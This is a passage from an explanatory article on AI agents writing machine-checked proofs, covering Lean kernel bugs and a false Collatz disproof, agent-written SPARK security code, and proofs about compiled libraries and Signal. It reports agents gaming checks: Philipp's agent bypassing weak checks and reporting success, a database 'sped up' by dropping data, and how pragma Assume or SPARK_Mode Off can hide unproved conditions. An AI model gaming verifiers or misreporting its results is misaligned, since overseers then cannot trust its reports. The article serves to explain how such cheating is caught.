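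Most Lean proofs use some or all of three standard axioms: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. The axioms a proof uses can change between versions of Lean, even if the proof's file stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the example of a one-line proof about even numbers, for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two of the standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three, because a lemma in Lean's library changed. An automatic check should therefore allow any of the three standard axioms and reject all others.

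Next, a separate kernel should recheck the finished proof. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny shows why with seven tiny files that all build successfully. One is valid, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Listing the axioms each proof uses exposes two of the six deceptive files. Another skips the kernel check during the build, and only a recheck rejects it. The remaining three use misleading definitions, so every kernel accepts them, and a person has to read the statement and its definitions to notice the problem.

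Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest, combines several of these steps. The user supplies one file with the approved theorem statement and another with the agent's proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and exports the result. It then confirms that the agent proved the approved statement using only permitted axioms. Finally, it passes the exported proof to a kernel in a separate process, where the agent's metaprograms can't interfere.

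A green tick in the editor is much weaker evidence. The security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in the function Lean uses to extract substrings. A screenshot in its *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, but it was not in the kernel.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

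On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's official kernel. De Moura had written in February that a proof "cannot be gamed", but this one had no placeholders, and both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

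According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file on 28 July to a short proof of `False`, the statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report and released it the same day.

The bug was in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways of building its values. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because "tree" appears inside another type, "list". To check the definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type.

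Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of the data inside them uses. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it built the auxiliary type, and it never checked what the proof had supplied for them. A proof could supply an invalid expression for such a parameter and use it to derive `False`. Lean normally rejects such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but a metaprogram can send a definition to the kernel directly.

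nanoda did check the phantom parameter. However, it had a separate bug, a missing check on expressions that extract one field from a structure. Kumar's proof used an invalid expression of exactly the kind that nanoda failed to reject. nanoda's developer had fixed this bug a week before the report of the kernel bug, but the proof passed the older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

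Comparator didn't stop the attack either, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). It did protect against an earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol and Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only by running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents. The Collatz exploit was in the exported proof itself, so a separate process gave no protection.

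### What the kernel bug means for earlier proofs

De Moura describes the bug as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic, so proofs that Lean accepted before July don't need rewriting. Their owners can recheck them with the repaired kernel and an up-to-date copy of nanoda. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to depend on the bug, because exploiting it takes a metaprogram and an invalid expression in the right place. Philipp's worry about agents trained with rewards for passing the verifier applies to Lean too.

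Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura replied that this would achieve little, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files directly. The kernel has to reject invalid definitions wherever they come from.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson drew a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), which criticises systems like Lean for storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them. He compares this to towing a spare car that also fails when the first breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He prefers a design in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. He also argues that systems that store proofs tend to put too much into the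 kernel.

Evidence from the following weeks is mixed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one that the search found. This weakens Paulson's point about independent checkers, although the search found the errors before nanoda did. But Lean's later release notes describe another bug that allowed a proof of `False`, which nanoda also accepted. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a third kernel, would have rejected that proof, but lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was a port of the official kernel's.

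Lean now includes more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a command introduced in October that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption.

One of the four, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof. Con-leche is also fast, checking the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library,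 in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and Gopinathan found the overflow in that runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler or runtime has the same bug as Lean's, so a proof that passes both versions is much safer. The approach is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof.

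Trust in Lean's logic also rests on an assumption. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Bresolin and Mamino compare it with standard set theory plus an axiom that certain very large infinite sets exist. They prove that the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, are provable in both systems. A statement about finite sequences of bytes can be translated into that language, so trusting Lean's logic for lean-zip's theorem requires no more faith than trusting this set theory. The extra axiom goes beyond what most mathematics needs, but the bugs of 2026 were all in software, not in the logic.

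### Making lean-zip faster

After completing the first proofs, agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proofs after each change. A change that broke a proof could not be merged until the proof passed again. This let the agents try aggressive optimisations without a person reviewing every line.

Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports a benchmark that Morrison published in July. lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, about a fifth less time than the 5.77 seconds a Rust library took. However, lean-zip used more memory, and other highly optimised libraries were faster. The benchmark doesn't compare lean-zip before and after the agents' changes, so it doesn't measure how much faster those changes made it.

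Lorica contrasts this with an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed every test. The round-trip theorem prevents the equivalent cheat in lean-zip, because a decompressor can't recover data that the compressor has thrown away.

It doesn't stop an agent from gaining speed by compressing less, so a benchmark has to measure output size as well as time. The equivalence proof that de Moura described in February could rule this out if it showed that the fast compressor produces the same output as the readable one. More generally, he recommends writing a simple, slow program that is obviously correct and having the agent prove that its fast version behaves identically. For a compressor, though, this would also prevent the agent from improving the compression.

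Cryptography suits this approach better because the correct output is usually fixed. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly language for six processor families. For each algorithm, the models proved in Lean that the assembly code matches a specification and that its running time doesn't reveal secret data. Its developers say that because of these proofs, they can make the code as complicated as they like to make it faster. The proofs rely on formal models of the processors' instructions, which people also have to trust.

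## Security software in Ada/SPARK written by one coding agent

lean-zip handles one file format. Tobias Philipp supervised a coding agent on a much wider range of software, which he describes in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026). The agent wrote classical cryptography, post-quantum cryptography (designed to withstand quantum computers) and several programs that depend on them. These include TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, IKEv2, which sets up keys for virtual private networks, a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, and a client for the chat network Matrix. The software is bare-metal, meaning that it can run without an operating system.

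The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and the prover accepted 49,280 proof obligations, the formulas it must show to be true. One agent worked at a time, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8. A human wrote at least one module, a hash map (a table for looking up values by key). It has 1,800 lines but 5,039 obligations, equal to about a tenth of the total.

### Contracts and proof obligations

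In SPARK, the specification of a procedure is its contract, which consists mainly of a precondition and a postcondition. The bank's transfer function could look like this, where `Natural` means a whole number from 0 to about 2.1 billion:

```
type Balances is array (Account) of Natural;

procedure Transfer (B : in out Balances; S, T : Account; M : Positive)
  with Pre  => S /= T
               and then M <= B (S)
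               and then B (T) <= Natural'Last - M,
       Post => B = (B'Old with delta S => B'Old (S) - M,
                                     T => B'Old (T) + M);

procedure Transfer (B : in out Balances; S, T : Account; M : Positive) is
begin
   B (S) := B (S) - M;
   B (T) := B (T) + M;
end Transfer;
```

The `delta` expression means the old balances with only the entries at `S` and `T` changed. The precondition needs its last line because SPARK's integers, like those in Verus, have a maximum.

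SPARK's prover, GNATprove, generates the proof obligations automatically and, like Dafny, passes them to a solver. For this procedure, it must prove that the payer's balance doesn't fall below zero, that the payee's balance doesn't exceed the maximum, and that the postcondition holds. If the developer deletes `M <= B (S)` from the precondition, the first check fails.

One line of code can produce many proof obligations. *Proof of Program Integrity*, a tutorial from AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, gives the example `A (I + J) := P / Q`. This assignment has five possible errors: the sum can overflow or fall outside the array, `Q` can be zero, the division can overflow, and the result can be negative when the array allows only natural numbers. The figure of 49,280 is therefore a better indication of the code's size than of how much of its behaviour Philipp specified.

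GNATprove checks one procedure at a time. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*, it verifies a contract against the procedure's body and assumes the same contract when it analyses the callers. This lets the method scale to large programs and limits one way an agent could cheat. The agent could make `Transfer` easy to prove by giving it an overly strict precondition, but GNATprove would then report a failure wherever verified code called `Transfer` without meeting that precondition. Like Dafny, GNATprove does not check calls from unverified code.

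### Levels of assurance

SPARK developers choose how much of a program's behaviour to specify. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* divides the possibilities into five levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the tools establish | For the transfer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code uses only the SPARK subset of Ada | No guarantee about its results |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data, no unintended access to global variables | It never uses a balance that nobody has set |
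| Silver | No run-time errors | No balance overflows or goes below zero |
| Gold | Selected key properties hold | For example, the total stays the same |
| Platinum | The code meets its full functional specification | Every balance is correct afterwards |

AdaCore recommends Silver as the default for critical software and calls Platinum rare because of its cost. At Silver, developers need few contracts, and the solvers typically prove 95% to 98% of the run-time checks automatically, leaving the rest for people to deal with.

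Philipp's agent proved full functional correctness for selected cryptographic primitives, the basic operations from which larger protocols are built. For everything else, it proved the absence of run-time errors, which corresponds to the Silver level. *The Prover Is the Judge* doesn't split the cryptographic library's lines and obligations by level, so readers can't calculate what share of the 77,700 lines has a proof of correct behaviour.

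Silver is still worth having in security software because it rules out buffer overflows, which attackers often use to take control of a program, for every input, including malicious ones. It doesn't cover running out of memory, so a parser that tried to reserve an impossible amount of memory, as lean-zip's did, could still crash. Silver also doesn't show that encryption keeps data secret, since an encryption procedure that returned its input unchanged would contain no run-time errors.

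### What the human and the agent each did

Earlier work gave language models less to do. According to *The Prover Is the Judge*, a 2025 system called Marmaragan added annotations to existing Ada code and discharged all the open proof obligations for 50.7% of its benchmark. Philipp's agent started from the published standards and wrote the code, the contracts, the tests and the structure of the proofs.

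Philipp supplied the standards, set the checks the agent had to pass, and reviewed specifications. GNATprove checked whether the code met its contracts, so neither he nor the agent had to argue that it was correct. A human had to check whether the contracts matched the standard, because GNATprove has no access to the standard.

A rejection from GNATprove often contains enough information for the agent to work out the next step. AdaCore's tutorial describes a procedure that should increase a number until it reaches a limit `C`, which starts at 100. The code looks correct, but GNATprove reports a counterexample in which `C` is 0. The programmer had assumed, but not stated, that `C` would never change. Declaring `C` a constant, or adding a precondition about it, completes the proof.

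At other times the code and contract are both correct, but the solver can't find the proof. In another of AdaCore's examples, three solvers fail to verify a short procedure for the greatest common divisor. By adding intermediate assertions, the programmer finds the step the solvers can't prove, which is that any number dividing both A − B and B also divides A. This is easy for a person to see, but automatic solvers are poor at reasoning about division and remainders. Cryptography uses a lot of both, so part of an agent's work is breaking such steps into pieces the solver can handle.

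An agent can also make an error message disappear without fixing anything. Philipp reports that when the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success. SPARK has several legitimate features that would serve this purpose. One is `pragma Assume`, which tells GNATprove to accept a condition without proof. If an agent put this line at the start of `Transfer`, it could delete the same condition from the precondition:

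```
pragma Assume (M <= B (S));
```

The procedure would then pass even though a caller could overdraw the account. An example in AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas* shows that GNATprove marks a check that relies on such an assumption as "proved", so the problem wouldn't show up in the final count of proved checks. An agent could also mark a procedure's body `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which makes GNATprove skip the body but still assume that the procedure's contract holds.

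These features exist because real programs interact with hardware and with code in other languages, which GNATprove can't analyse. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* therefore tells developers to review every justification and every unanalysed procedure. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* links each of the prover's assumptions to a step in the company's development process that must ensure it holds. The simplest precaution with an agent is to let it edit the code but require a person to approve any change that adds an assumption or switches off analysis.

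### The estimate of 20 to 40 times less supervision

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The work took about six weeks by hand and about six hours of supervision with the agent.

Six weeks of manual work at 40 hours a week is 240 hours, which is 40 times the six hours of supervision and gives the top of the range. The ratio would be 20 if the supervision had actually taken twelve hours or the manual work three full weeks. The range therefore reflects uncertainty about a single case, not a spread of results across the TLS, IKEv2 and Matrix code.

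FrodoKEM may also be an easy case for an agent, because it is largely matrix arithmetic and its standard describes each operation in pseudocode. A protocol such as IKEv2 must track many messages, errors and time limits, and nobody has compared the two ways of working on it.

The ratio counts only human time and leaves out the cost of running the models. It would also shrink if people did all the review the software needs before anyone relies on it. Philipp didn't separately audit the tests the agent generated, although he considers them in particular need of review. FrodoKEM is one of the places where the prover missed a defect, so a fair comparison has to include the time spent finding and correcting it.

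*Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* describes a smaller trial that suggests a more modest saving. Its writer, who had only a superficial knowledge of SPARK, asked Claude Code to write and verify a fast method for computing powers. This took about an hour, and the writer would have expected to need several hours alone. The program is tiny and the manual time is a guess, but the saving is far enough below 20 to 40 that this range shouldn't be treated as a general rate.

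### The defects that escaped proof

GNATprove missed some defects in Philipp's software. Known-answer tests, connections to other programs and human review of the specifications caught them. A known-answer test runs the code on a fixed input and compares the output with one published with the standard.

One defect was a mismatch between the specification of FrodoKEM's encoder and the standard. The encoder places the bits of a secret into an 8 × 8 matrix of numbers. *FrodoKEM* (Longa, Bos and colleagues, 2025) defines the encoder with a short loop that takes B bits at a time, reads them as a number and multiplies that number by q/2ᴮ. B is 2, 3 or 4, depending on the version of FrodoKEM, and q is 32,768 in the smallest version and 65,536 in the other two.

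A hypothetical mistake shows why a prover can't notice a mismatch of this kind. In the middle version, B is 3. If the secret begins with the bits 1, 0, 1, the encoder reads them as 5, because the first bit is worth 1 and the third is worth 4. The first entry in the matrix should be:

5 × 65,536 / 2³ = 40,960

Suppose the contract uses B = 2 instead, which is right for the smallest version. It then requires the encoder to read only the bits 1, 0, which make 1, and the first entry becomes:

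1 × 65,536 / 2² = 16,384

GNATprove would accept an encoder that produces 16,384 and reject one that produces the correct answer. A known-answer test would expose the mistake because its expected output comes from outside the project. A test the agent wrote might miss it, since the agent could use the same wrong value of B in the test as in the code and the contract.

The second defect was a transposed key derivation in the code for SSH, the protocol people use to log in to remote computers. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol*, specify how both sides turn the secret they share into separate keys for encryption and for detecting altered messages. Each key is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of several values joined in a fixed order:

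key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening messages, and X is a letter from A to F that selects which key to produce. If a program swaps two of these values, the hash function still returns a key of the right length, so there is no run-time error for GNATprove to find. Philipp notes that only a machine-readable version of the standard would turn the mistake into a failed proof obligation.

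Testing the program against itself wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because two copies would derive the same wrong keys and connect normally. An independent implementation would reveal it, because it would derive different keys and be unable to read the messages. Philipp therefore treats interoperability as the main protection against errors that the agent's code and tests share. He tested against OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, with and without post-quantum key exchange, and against strongSwan, a program for virtual private networks.

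None of these checks covers the security of the protocols themselves. A TLS or IKEv2 implementation could follow its contracts, pass the published tests and connect to other programs, yet accept a message at the wrong moment and let an attacker impersonate someone. Philipp proposes adding Tamarin, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. He also suggests having several agents implement the same standard independently and comparing the results. That would help only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and they may not if they run on the same language model.

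Finally, as with lean-zip, the compiler belongs to the trusted base.

### How far the results carry over

Philipp's main conclusion is that an agent can be trusted to establish only as much as its checks can test. The defects he reports fit this well. The agent produced code without run-time errors, which were strictly checked, but made mistakes in following the standards, where the checks had nothing to compare the code with.

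One person chose the tasks, supervised the agents and reported the faults. Nobody gave the same tasks to an agent that had the published tests but no prover, so the study can't show how many faults GNATprove prevented. A capable model might have avoided many of them without it. The switch from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 also makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from that of a better model. The known defects are only those that some check happened to find, so their number doesn't indicate how many remain.

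Agents have also written large verified programs without Philipp's methods or SPARK. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F*, another language for verified programming, reports that agents built a verified TLS 1.3 implementation with more than 100,000 lines of code and proofs. The implementation can connect to OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

Trials published by AdaCore, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, show the same difference between levels. In one, a developer used an agent to write navigation software for a simulated rover. The agent proved the code to Silver without help and wrote the Gold contracts itself, but had mixed success in proving them. In another, AdaCore reports that an agent wrote and proved much of a program's routine code, such as text handling, on the first pass, even though models are trained on far less SPARK than Python or C.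 Together with Philipp's results, these trials are good evidence that agents can routinely reach Silver, but the evidence for full functional correctness is weaker.

People write mistaken specifications too. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library. Two are in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a post-quantum method with the same purpose as FrodoKEM. The company is in a bitter dispute with the library's makers, who had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Apple found a real defect while verifying its own version of ML-KEM, and it also combines proofs with conventional methods, as Otto reports for CyberScoop.

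Philipp would like standards bodies to publish formal specifications alongside their prose and test vectors. An agent would then have to prove its code against the official specification instead of its own interpretation of the standard, and the FrodoKEM error would have caused a proof to fail. The official specification could still contain errors, but many more people would check it than read the contracts in one project.

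## Proofs about compiled programs: open-source libraries and Signal

The proofs about lean-zip and Philipp's SPARK software concern source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. In autumn 2026, agents in two projects wrote proofs about machine code. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, on open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind worked on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Most of these programs already existed, so the agents mainly had to write the proofs.

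### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects for free, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

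Each project in OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that pass the fuzzer's data to the library. A simplified one for cJSON, a C library that reads the data format JSON, could look like this:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    cJSON *tree = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
    cJSON_Delete(tree);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function on each input, and the test contains no expected answer. Anthropic and Theorem kept such tests and changed the claim from "no crash on the inputs we tried" to a statement about every input up to a size limit:

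∀d. size(d) < 64 MB ⇒ the compiled test, run on d, exits normally

Here d is any sequence of bytes. Exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude proved statements of this form for 239 tests, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

The approach avoids much of the work that made the earlier projects difficult. Nobody had to write a specification for each library from scratch, because the library's developers had already decided what to test. However, the theorem has the same gaps as the test. The test above never converts a JSON tree back into text, so a proof about it would not cover that part of cJSON.

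### From a failed proof to a patch

To prove such a statement, Claude needed a formal model of the processor. The model defines how each RISC-V instruction changes the memory and the registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. The proof then follows the program instruction by instruction, using loop invariants as in Dafny.

Suppose a parser skips the spaces at the start of its input with this loop, where register `a0` holds the address of the next byte and `a1` holds the address just past the end of the input:

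```
      li    t1, 32          # 32 is the code for a space
loop: lbu   t0, 0(a0)       # read the byte at address a0
      addi  a0, a0, 1       # move on by one byte
      beq   t0, t1, loop    # if the byte was a space, repeat
```

The read is safe only if `a0` is less than `a1`. That is true on the first pass if the input isn't empty. But each pass increases `a0`, and nothing in the loop compares it with `a1`, so the proof gets stuck. This is a real bug, because the loop reads past the end if the input is all spaces. On a real processor, such a read often returns whatever data is next in memory instead of crashing, so a theorem about machine code has to rule out memory errors explicitly.

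The patch is a length check in the C source. After compilation, the loop begins with one more instruction, which leaves the loop when `a0` reaches `a1`:

```
loop: bgeu  a0, a1, done
```

Now `a0` is always less than `a1` when the processor reaches the read, and the proof can continue. In other cases, the program is correct but Claude has failed to find a strong enough invariant. An input that triggers the error proves that the program has a bug.

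A fuzzer would find this hypothetical bug quickly, but it can run for years without producing the rare input that triggers a different bug. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. The bugs include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and some logic errors.

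When Claude patched a library, the proof applied to the patched version. People who still run the old version don't have that guarantee, and a patch reaches them only if someone maintains the project. Maintenance can falter, as it did with cJSON. Joshua Rogers found 33 security issues in it using a mix of AI, fuzzing and manual review, and Coopersmith (2026), in *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON*, forwarded the findings to a security mailing list in July. Rogers wrote that development had been more or less stagnant for four years and that nobody had merged some of the fixes already available.

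The total of 239 includes only the successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for tests that Claude could not prove. Anthropic is releasing the finished proofs for programs that needed no changes, so outsiders can check them.

### The cost of 180 million lines

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. For cJSON, Anthropic reports 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio for seL4 was 23 to one. For CompCert it was eight to one, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

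These ratios exaggerate the difference because one line of C can become many machine instructions. The compiled file also includes code from the standard C library, which the count of 391 lines leaves out. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. The ratio is about 33 lines per instruction, not far from seL4's ratio per line of C.

Nobody has to read these lines, so their main cost is computing. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. If a line of proof takes ten tokens, which is a guess, writing the cJSON proof once takes 6.3 million tokens and writing all 180 million lines takes 1.8 billion. Failed attempts and the error messages Claude reads would increase the total, perhaps several times over, while any lines generated by a script would reduce it. By comparison, Moon and Varshney's proofs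 about a minimal agent framework used at most 3.4 million tokens per run, including everything the models read.

In human time, the project was quick. Anthropic said it took a few weeks.

Proofs about compiled programs also take work to maintain. A new version of the compiler can produce different machine code from the same source, and then at least part of the proof needs repair. A proof about source code stays valid after a compiler update, but it doesn't cover the compiler. For a library that changes every week, the recurring maintenance could matter more than the work of writing the first proof.

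### What machine code removes from the trusted base

A proof about the compiled file does not require trusting the compiler, assembler or linker. If the compiler introduces an error that can crash the program, the proof fails. Nor does the proof rely on a formal definition of the source language, which Leroy considered the most delicate part of what CompCert's users had to trust.

Compiler faults matter more when agents also write the compilers. Regehr (2026) discusses a C compiler written by Claude that miscompiled 14 of 101 randomly generated test programs. He does not consider it comparable to production compilers such as GCC and Clang, which are far more reliable. Still, a compiler can turn a correct source program into an incorrect executable, and a proof about the executable would rule out any such error that violates the theorem. It would also cover the executable's run-time code,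 where Gopinathan found the overflow that lean-zip's theorems could not exclude.

In exchange, people have to trust a formal model of the processor. RISC-V has an official one, written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The Ethereum Foundation's list of what must still be trusted in a different RISC-V project includes the Sail model, the tools that translate it into the prover's language, the theorem statements and any axioms. Checking the processor model is worth the effort because many proofs can use it. Leip (2026) argues in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that such a model is also simpler than a full model of a source language, and that machine-code proofs therefore need a much smaller trusted base.

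A contributor to zkSecurity's research notes read a 2013 paper about proving machine code correct and wanted to try it, but was put off by the labour of writing the proofs by hand. The contributor now has Claude Code write RISC-V assembly directly, without a higher-level language, and prove it correct in Lean.

### The conditions on the 239 proofs

Anthropic's theorems describe a program in a simplified environment, and each simplification excludes some ways in which real software fails:

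| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A single thread | Errors that occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other |
| A static binary, which contains all the code it needs | Faults in shared libraries that most programs load when they start |
| A model of Linux | Cases where the real operating system behaves differently from the model |
| A fixed amount of memory | Behaviour with a different memory limit |
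| Inputs under 64 MB | Errors that only a larger file can trigger |

The choice of processor is a bigger restriction in practice. Leip quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs are about RISC-V programs that use musl, a simpler C library. A copy of libexpat on an ordinary laptop is a different sequence of instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The laptop's owner can still benefit from the bug fixes, because Claude made those in the source code.

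Leip's company, Zellic, is working with another company, V12, to extend this kind of proof to x86, which is considerably harder. Before a plain C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. Comparing two strings takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the version Leip's team had to verify, but 14 instructions with 4 jumps in musl.

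The team began in mid-September 2026, using frontier models guided by human experts. By the end of October, it had what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. The theorem assumes one particular processor and a Linux kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and it allows the program to crash during start-up. The x86 work removes one of the major restrictions, at least for small programs, but most of the others remain, including the requirement that programs be single-threaded and statically linked.

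### Why "cannot crash" is a weak property

A JSON parser that ignores its input and returns an empty result cannot crash, so it would satisfy the no-crash theorem. Philipp's agent proved roughly the same property at the Silver level, although Anthropic's theorems also cover the compiled code.

As at that level, the main benefit is protection against memory errors that attackers could exploit. A no-crash proof gives much less protection against logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unstated rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

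How much a theorem covers depends partly on the fuzz test. Some tests contain assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. If a test for the transfer function asserted that the total balance stays the same, a proof that the assertion never fails would show that no money disappears. If a test for a compression library compressed data, decompressed it and asserted that the result matched the original, the no-crash theorem would become a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's. Developers can easily get stronger theorems by adding assertions to fuzz tests, since they can write them in the programming language they already use.

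OpenNET reports that Claude proved a stronger property for one piece of software: the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. A parser that always returned an empty result would fail that kind of specification. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The kernel's zlib and the 123 libraries could all be called formally verified, so a useful claim has to name the exact property that was proved.

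Many systems have no specification to prove code against. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes replacing the Python software through which customers reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that includes them all. Anthropic used the old version as its reference instead, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the two. Such comparisons can establish agreement only on the requests tested, and they carry over any mistakes in the old version that nobody recognises.

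### A Python interpreter with a proof

In one part of Anthropic and Theorem's project, Claude wrote both the program and the proof, which is close to verified code generation. The program is an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust and verified with Verus. Because Verus works on Rust source code, this proof does depend on the Rust compiler. It also relies on the solver z3, whereas the library proofs rely on Rocq's small kernel.

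The interpreter needed a specification of what Python programs do, but Python has no precise written definition. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that in practice the language is whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. CPython consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C plus a large library, and the manual barely covers unusual cases.

The Verus proof shows that the interpreter follows a formal specification of Python's behaviour, and testing provides evidence that the specified behaviour matches CPython's. According to OpenNET, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining programs, roughly 850, all involved known edge cases.

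Anthropic also planted seven bugs in the interpreter, which is a good way to test a specification. For example, Python's whole-number division rounds −7 divided by 2 down to −4, while Rust's ordinary division gives −3. If the interpreter used Rust's division and the proof still passed, the specification would have a gap. Seven bugs can test only a few of a language's rules, so the random programs are the broader check.

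Andrews and Zhang try to make the specification more reliable. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then had to accept the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the proofs had led to 418 bug reports about CPython. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary Python code. The accepted functions make up 16% of CPython, so a specification of the whole language is still a long way off. The bugs also make it questionable to use CPython as the definition of correct behaviour, because a faithful copy would reproduce the crashes.

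### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Signal's encryption needs a more ambitious specification, one that requires messages to stay secret even when an attacker controls the network. Philipp's TLS and IKEv2 code had no proof of such secrecy.

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* on 10 November that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. AlphaProof Code is a system of agents based on DeepMind's Gemini models. The agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean, and the project took five people four weeks.

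That is about five months of work for one person. The seL4 kernel proof took 11 person-years, though the two projects proved different properties of different programs.

People reviewed the specification. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) describes the result as a proof that the implementation has the properties the team specified. DeepMind has published the proof files, so other experts can examine those properties.

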